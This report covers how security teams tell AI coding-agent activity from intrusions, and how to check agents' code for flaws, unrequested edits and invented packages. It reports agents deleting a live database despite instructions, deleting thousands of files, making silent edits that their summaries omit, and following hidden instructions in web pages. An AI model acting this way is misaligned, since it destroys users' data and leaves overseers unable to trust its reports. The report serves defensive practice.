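The session used the connection to publish a local service, logged in from outside to what looked like that service, and requested a summary of spending. These actions fit a developer testing a business dashboard with an agent's help, but somebody who had obtained the password could have done much the same. Elastic left the case open, and it advises analysts to record both explanations when the evidence supports both.

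The alarm was useful even if the developer had asked for all of this. The session may have exposed an administrative application to the internet, and it put a password in the text of a command, where monitoring software can record it.

Elastic's published evidence includes the commands but not the developer's request. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes an investigation in March and April 2026 in which the analysts had both. A developer who was using Codex to build two web applications on a Linux computer complained to it about loud fans. Codex suggested slowing the processor, which quietened them. The fans were loud because a hidden program was using the computer to generate cryptocurrency for a criminal, and that program kept running.

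When the developer installed Huntress's security software, it raised alarms about both Codex and real intruders. One of Codex's harmless commands checked whether an application was responding, which an intruder exploring the machine might also do. The analysts read the agent's session logs and chat history and matched its commands to the developer's requests by time. Huntress calls this context "essential" for separating the agent's activity from the attackers', but says the work is time-consuming.

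At least two groups of attackers were active on the computer, and they stole login keys and cloud credentials. An analyst who had dismissed the alarms because a developer was using Codex would have missed the attackers. Investigators also can't count on complete records. In April, the attackers deleted more than 40 log files.

### Whether to make exceptions for agents

One response to the false alarms is to exclude the normal activity of known agents from the rules. Sophos argues that some rules need this because agents have changed what normal activity looks like. It has already adjusted a rule written more than five years ago to catch a text-formatting trick in malicious commands. Agents format harmless commands similarly, so the formatting alone is now weaker evidence of an attack.

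Fishbein recommends that security teams start by adjusting the rules that produce the most noise. Across the noisiest detections, 77% to 99% of the alerts about AI activity were benign. Closing these alerts leaves analysts less time to investigate activity that exposes every password on a machine.

The other response is to keep the rules because the action is dangerous whoever performs it. Sophos takes this view of decrypting browser credentials, listing saved logins, writing to startup folders and switching between download tools after a block. A thief can use a file of passwords even if an agent created it by accident. Elastic likewise warns against automatically closing an alert just because Claude or Cursor started the command.

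The two responses are compatible because they can apply to different rules. An exception makes the most sense for a rule triggered by the style of a command, and the least sense for one triggered by what the command exposes. The repeated download is harder to classify. The Hacker News, a security news site, suggests that companies can usually limit alarms about an agent's retries, while Sophos lists them among the actions that defenders have good reason to flag. An exception for downloads from well-known sites would have let Codex fetch Python without permitting downloads from anywhere else.

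How a company defines an exception matters as much as which rule it applies to. The Hacker News lists three possible criteria: the program that started the command, the agent's working folder, and the reputation of the download source. Relying on the first alone is risky. One fake product in Sophos's casework was malware in a file named after Claude's program, so an exception based only on the filename would have covered it. Checking the publisher's digital signature would normally exclude a fake, but the exception would still cover a genuine agent that installs a malicious package or follows instructions hidden in a web page.

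For that reason, Elastic (2026) maintains a rule that picks out alerts caused by AI coding tools, rather than suppressing them, so that analysts can examine them sooner. Elastic says these alerts may indicate hidden instructions, malicious skills or a compromised package. Few of Intezer's alerts were attacks, so most of what such a rule finds is probably harmless, and the rule is practical only if analysts can check each alert quickly.

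In Fishbein's data, agents running with permission requests switched off were the main form of unsafe use and also the largest source of false positives. A company that silenced every alert from those sessions would remove many of these false alarms, but it could also miss real problems in sessions where nobody approves the agent's commands before they run. Sophos therefore treats the alarms partly as a question of what companies should let agents do. In October 2026, it released a product that finds the AI tools in use at a company and enforces policies on them (Gibson, 2026, *Sophos launches AI Defense*).

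## Which checks catch unsafe code and unrequested edits

Security software raises an alarm only when an agent is already running commands. Developers can also act earlier by wording the request carefully, checking the finished patch, and looking up packages before anyone installs them. Each measure covers only some of the problems, and some reduce one problem while making another worse.

### Asking for secure code

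Wu and colleagues reran four models on all 450 LSCBench tasks with a one-sentence security reminder added to the request, asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

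The reminder did little harm to functionality, changing the share of tasks with working code by at most 3.2 percentage points. For three of the models, the security gains were much larger than the 1 to 8 points Kabanov measured from a simple instruction to follow best practice. Leaving security out of the request therefore explains more of the problem than Kabanov's results suggest, although the studies used different models, tasks and wording.

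Even with the reminder, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were insecure. The three models that improved wrote secure code for about half the tasks involving file paths or memory errors, where careful coding is often enough. Results stayed poor on tasks where the program had to withhold certain data or refuse to contact certain addresses. A general reminder doesn't include the rules specific to a program, such as that sales staff should see only their own region's figures.

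A longer list of requirements can reduce the number of security findings, but it can also have side effects. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web applications from written specifications, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without. The paragraph asked for parameterised queries, strong protection of stored passwords, access control and other standard defences. Scanners reported an average of 20.1 findings per application without the paragraph and 13.5 with it. Most of the improvement was in basic settings, such as those that control how browsers handle login cookies. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

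The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of packages that each application declared, from about three to more than six. High-severity warnings about packages, which the tools could rate only for JavaScript, rose from 198 to 344. This increase was larger than the fall in warnings about the applications' own code. Warnings per package did not rise, so the total rose because the agents used more packages.

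Some of the extra packages had no purpose. In 38 comparisons, the specification described an application with no user accounts. The agents still added a login or session package in 36 of them when the prompt included the security paragraph, and in 17 when it did not. They apparently treated the paragraph's requirements as features to build. The paragraph also raised the median generation time from 180 to 350 seconds for Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds for Codex.

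Andročec suggests naming the libraries as well as the protections. Twelve of the JavaScript applications met the requirements with packages that needed no extra build tools, and none of them had a high-severity package warning, while all 67 applications that used at least one of the alternatives did. This comparison is only suggestive, because the agents chose the packages themselves and the group of 12 is small. The scanner findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities. The applications were also new, and an existing project would already have many of the settings that improved.

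Security requirements can also make a program less likely to work. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 86% of the working solutions written under such requirements resisted every attack, compared with 65% of those written without a reminder. But the number of solutions that were both working and secure was nearly the same, at 18 out of 28 with the requirements and 17 without. These figures imply that the number of working solutions fell from 26 to 21 with the requirements. When an agent wrote the code, the combined score for working and secure code was slightly lower with the requirements, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

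### Asking for small changes

Developers can also ask the model to leave existing code alone. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew how small each repair could be, and asked models to fix the bugs. One function needed only a single changed line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks and conversions that no test required.

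The researchers then added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Excess editing, measured as the share of the function changed beyond the known repair, fell from 0.195 to 0.131 on average. In a function of 100 tokens, that means about 13 unnecessary token changes instead of 20. The share of successful repairs on these tasks rose by 2.3 percentage points.

However, the functions averaged about ten lines, and agents work on whole projects. Goel and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which asking for minimal changes barely helped at that scale. Goel's group had planned to test such prompts but did not run the experiment. The instruction is easy to include, but there is little evidence that it would stop an agent from editing the invoice page.

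Asking an agent to match the project's style can make its code less secure if the existing code is insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents tend to reproduce the security of the code around them, and that telling them to follow existing conventions strengthens this tendency. Nearby flaws of a kind that didn't apply to the new task had only small, inconsistent effects. If the sales page builds its queries by joining text, an agent told to match the existing code may be more likely to build the date filter the same way.

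### Removing unneeded code from a finished patch

Goel and colleagues tested two ways to remove unneeded code from patches that had solved their SWE-bench Verified tasks. They used their stricter definition of unneeded code, under which a block also counts as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch.

In the self-audit, a model received the task and the patch, had to justify each block of changes, and dropped the blocks it could not justify. In pruning, a program undid one block at a time and reran the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests. If the tests still passed, the program left the block out. Neither method used the benchmark's new tests for the task, because a developer would not normally have them.

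The results are given as recall, the share of unneeded blocks that a method removes, and precision, the share of removed blocks that were unneeded. Suppose a large patch contains ten unneeded blocks. If the self-audit removes four of them and two needed blocks, its recall is 4/10, or 40%, and its precision is 4/6, or 67%. If pruning removes seven unneeded blocks and eight needed ones, its recall is 7/10, or 70%, but its precision is 7/15, or 47%.

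| | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Recall | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Precision | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Patches that still passed afterwards | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Pruning worked for only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, mostly because the agents' logs for the others contained no test command that the program could run separately. The two columns therefore cover different sets of patches and can't be compared exactly.

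Pruning broke about one patch in nine, which is a lot of damage for the sake of tidier code. Most of the needed blocks it removed handled situations that no available test covered. In the date filter, pruning would delete the warning about reversed dates if no test tried them. A developer could instead use the results as a list of blocks to inspect, although about half the entries would be code worth keeping.

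The self-audit broke few patches but left nearly two-thirds of the unneeded code in place. Among the blocks that the task's tests did not need, the models dropped 40.5% of the more troubling ones, which changed behaviour where the developer's patch did not, compared with 14.7% of those that matched the developer's patch.

Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed reduced the number of code blocks only from 7,419 to 7,269, because most of the unneeded code was already there by then.

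Pruning can also miss out-of-scope edits. It would keep the rewritten date function from the earlier example because the filter's tests depend on it, and any change to the invoices would remain too.

### Rejecting revisions that weaken security

Chen and colleagues designed SCAFFOLD-CEGIS to stop code from losing its protections over repeated revisions. Each round has four steps.

1. The system searches the current code for protective parts, such as a parameterised query or a function that checks users' input, and records them.
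2. The model writes a revision, with instructions to keep those parts.
3. The system checks that the tests pass, static analysis finds no new serious flaws, the change stays within a size limit, and the most important recorded protections are still there.
4. If the revision fails a check, the system tells the model why and lets it try again. If the model runs out of attempts, the system keeps the previous version.

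The researchers compared this system with simpler safeguards, using GPT-5-Nano and 96 chains of ten revisions. Claude Opus 4.5 then reviewed the final programs for weakened security that static analysis can miss, such as a deleted input check.

| Safeguard | Chains with more serious scanner findings | Chains with weaker security, according to the AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
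| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Scanner must find nothing new | 0% | 20.8% |
| Both tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

These safeguards reject any revision that adds a serious scanner finding, so the zeros follow from the design and the last column is more informative. Chen and colleagues argue that using a scanner alone made hidden weakening worse, perhaps because clean scans led the model to make larger rewrites. But the rise from 12.5% to 20.8% amounts to only eight chains and could be due to chance. The rate was also back at 12.5% when the researchers required both tests and a clean scan.

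The drop from 12 chains to two with the full system is stronger evidence, but it still depends on the AI reviewer's judgement. The researchers report confirming only three example cases by hand. The experiment also covered only 24 programs, each in a single file.

The system completed 77% of the requested tasks, compared with 100% when no check could reject a revision. It completed only 66% when the model wasn't told why its revisions were rejected. The extra tests, scans and attempts also take time.

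Developers could use a similar gate to enforce scope. A script that rejects any patch touching the invoice files would work even if compaction had removed the rule from the model's context. It would not catch a change to a shared function outside those files that alters the invoices. Chen and colleagues did not test a gate for enforcing scope.

### Checking packages before installation

The simplest check on a package is to look up its name in the registry. If the name isn't there, the model probably invented it or gave a real package's import name instead of its registry name. Installing a missing package would usually fail anyway, so the lookup mainly saves the developer an error message. It misses the dangerous case, in which an attacker has already registered the invented name, because the registry then lists the package.

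*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* describes a detector that tries to cover both cases. The researchers tested it on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models, 244 of which contained an invented import. The detector's registry check raised 225 flags, 215 of them correct, for a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 88.1%. These scores are partly circular, because the researchers also used a registry lookup to decide which imports were invented.

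The detector also looks for registered packages that are less than 180 days old and have only one release, no named author or almost no description. This added ten flags, all for two packages, and lowered the precision to 91.5% because the test counted every registered package as harmless. The researchers did not determine whether either package was malicious. The detector gave these flags a probability of about 30%, which is a reason to review a package rather than block it automatically.

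A developer doing routine work might rarely see a flag. The 1,134 answers to ordinary programming tasks contained no invented imports, and all 244 cases came from requests about obscure or made-up libraries. Churilov found invented names in 2% to 3% of generations, but used different requests and also counted install commands.

Raj and Sahu also combined a registry lookup with a check of the package's details. Their classifier scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but each test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names. A one-line rule based on the number of listed maintainers and whether the package had a GitHub link did about as well. An attacker could easily add a convincing link, and a new but legitimate package might have neither sign of trust.

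In the same study, retrying with a related model did not help much. After Llama 3.1 8B had used up its attempts, a larger Llama model also failed in 71 of 85 cases, often inventing the same names. Raj and Sahu recommend a backup model from another family, though they did not test one.

Databases of known malicious packages can catch malware under a registered name, but only after somebody has identified it. A company can also limit agents to approved packages, which delays work whenever a project needs a new one. Package checks don't cover scam web addresses, which most of the guardrails tested in *Scam2Prompt* also missed.

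### Limiting the damage at run time

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that contains only what the agent needs for the task. If the agent deletes files there, it destroys only copies, unless the sandbox leads back to the originals, as the test copy did when Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 working files. Limiting the sandbox's internet connections to approved addresses also makes it harder for a malicious calendar package to send stolen passwords to an attacker. Setting up a sandbox takes work, and an agent may fail at a task because it can't reach something it needs.

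Restricted permissions limit what the agent can do outside the sandbox. Replit's agent deleted the live database despite Jason Lemkin's instructions, but it could not have done so through a database account without permission to delete records. At PocketOS, a credential limited to the test system would have protected the live data.

Official and industry guidance supports these limits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Software Development Framework* (2022) recommends separating and protecting each environment used to develop software. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*. It recommends giving models only the permissions they need and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. However, a developer who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands may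 stop reading them.

Version control programs such as Git store earlier versions of a project, so a developer can undo an agent's edits. They don't normally protect live databases or work that nobody has saved to the project's history. An agent with enough access can also rewrite that history, so the developer needs a copy that the agent can't change. The same applies to backups, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

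| Failure | What can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes how invoices round their totals | Version control, once somebody notices | Wrong invoices already sent |
| The agent deletes files or a live database | A separate backup or a delay before deletion | Lost work since the last backup |
| The agent writes a vulnerability | A later patch | Harm from attacks before the patch |
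| A malicious package steals passwords | Nothing, though the developer can replace the passwords | Anything the thief has already taken |
| A script sends cryptocurrency to a scammer | Usually nothing | The lost money |

Backups and version control work best against unwanted edits and deletions. Sandboxes and restricted permissions matter more against theft because they act before the damage occurs.

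### Reading the changes

Of these checks, only the self-audit compares the whole patch with the developer's request. A person still has to make that comparison, and there is limited evidence on how well people do it.

Smaller patches seem easier to review. Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of successful repairs. In 94.8% of the pairs where most of the developers found one repair easier to review, that repair had less excess editing. The functions were short, and the study did not measure how many problems the developers found. Goel and colleagues also cite research at Google in which larger changes took longer to review.

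People can catch problems that tests miss. Goel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. But according to Chen and colleagues, Perry's team found that developers using AI assistants often failed to recognise insecure suggestions. These studies don't show how quickly detection falls as a patch grows, because none of them planted known problems in patches of different sizes and measured what share reviewers caught.

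A reviewer can start with the list of changed files. If the invoice page appears in a patch for a sales filter, the reviewer can question that change before reading any code. The list of packages is worth checking next, since Andročec considers it the part developers are least likely to read.

Code that looks unnecessary also needs careful reading, because tests are less likely to catch bugs in it. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in patches written by coding agents, the agents' own tests caught 73.2% of the bugs in needed code but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code.

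A second AI model may help review the code. Wu and colleagues tested six models on 450 tasks. The best single model wrote secure code for 113 tasks, but for 198 tasks at least one of the six did, so different models avoid different flaws. The test covered only writing code, though, and a model may not notice a flaw in another's code even if it would have avoided the flaw itself.

The agent's summary can't replace reading the changes, because silent edits are by definition missing from it. Asking the model to audit itself isn't enough either. In the self-audit, models kept nearly two-thirds of the unneeded blocks even when they had to justify each one.

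An accurate summary can also leave out the problem. In one LSCBench task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a file that imports data from uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests. An accurate summary could have included all of that, but the code failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded text with an unsafe default setting. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe setting for the same task. A reviewer would have had to notice one call in a 207-line file to catch the mistake.
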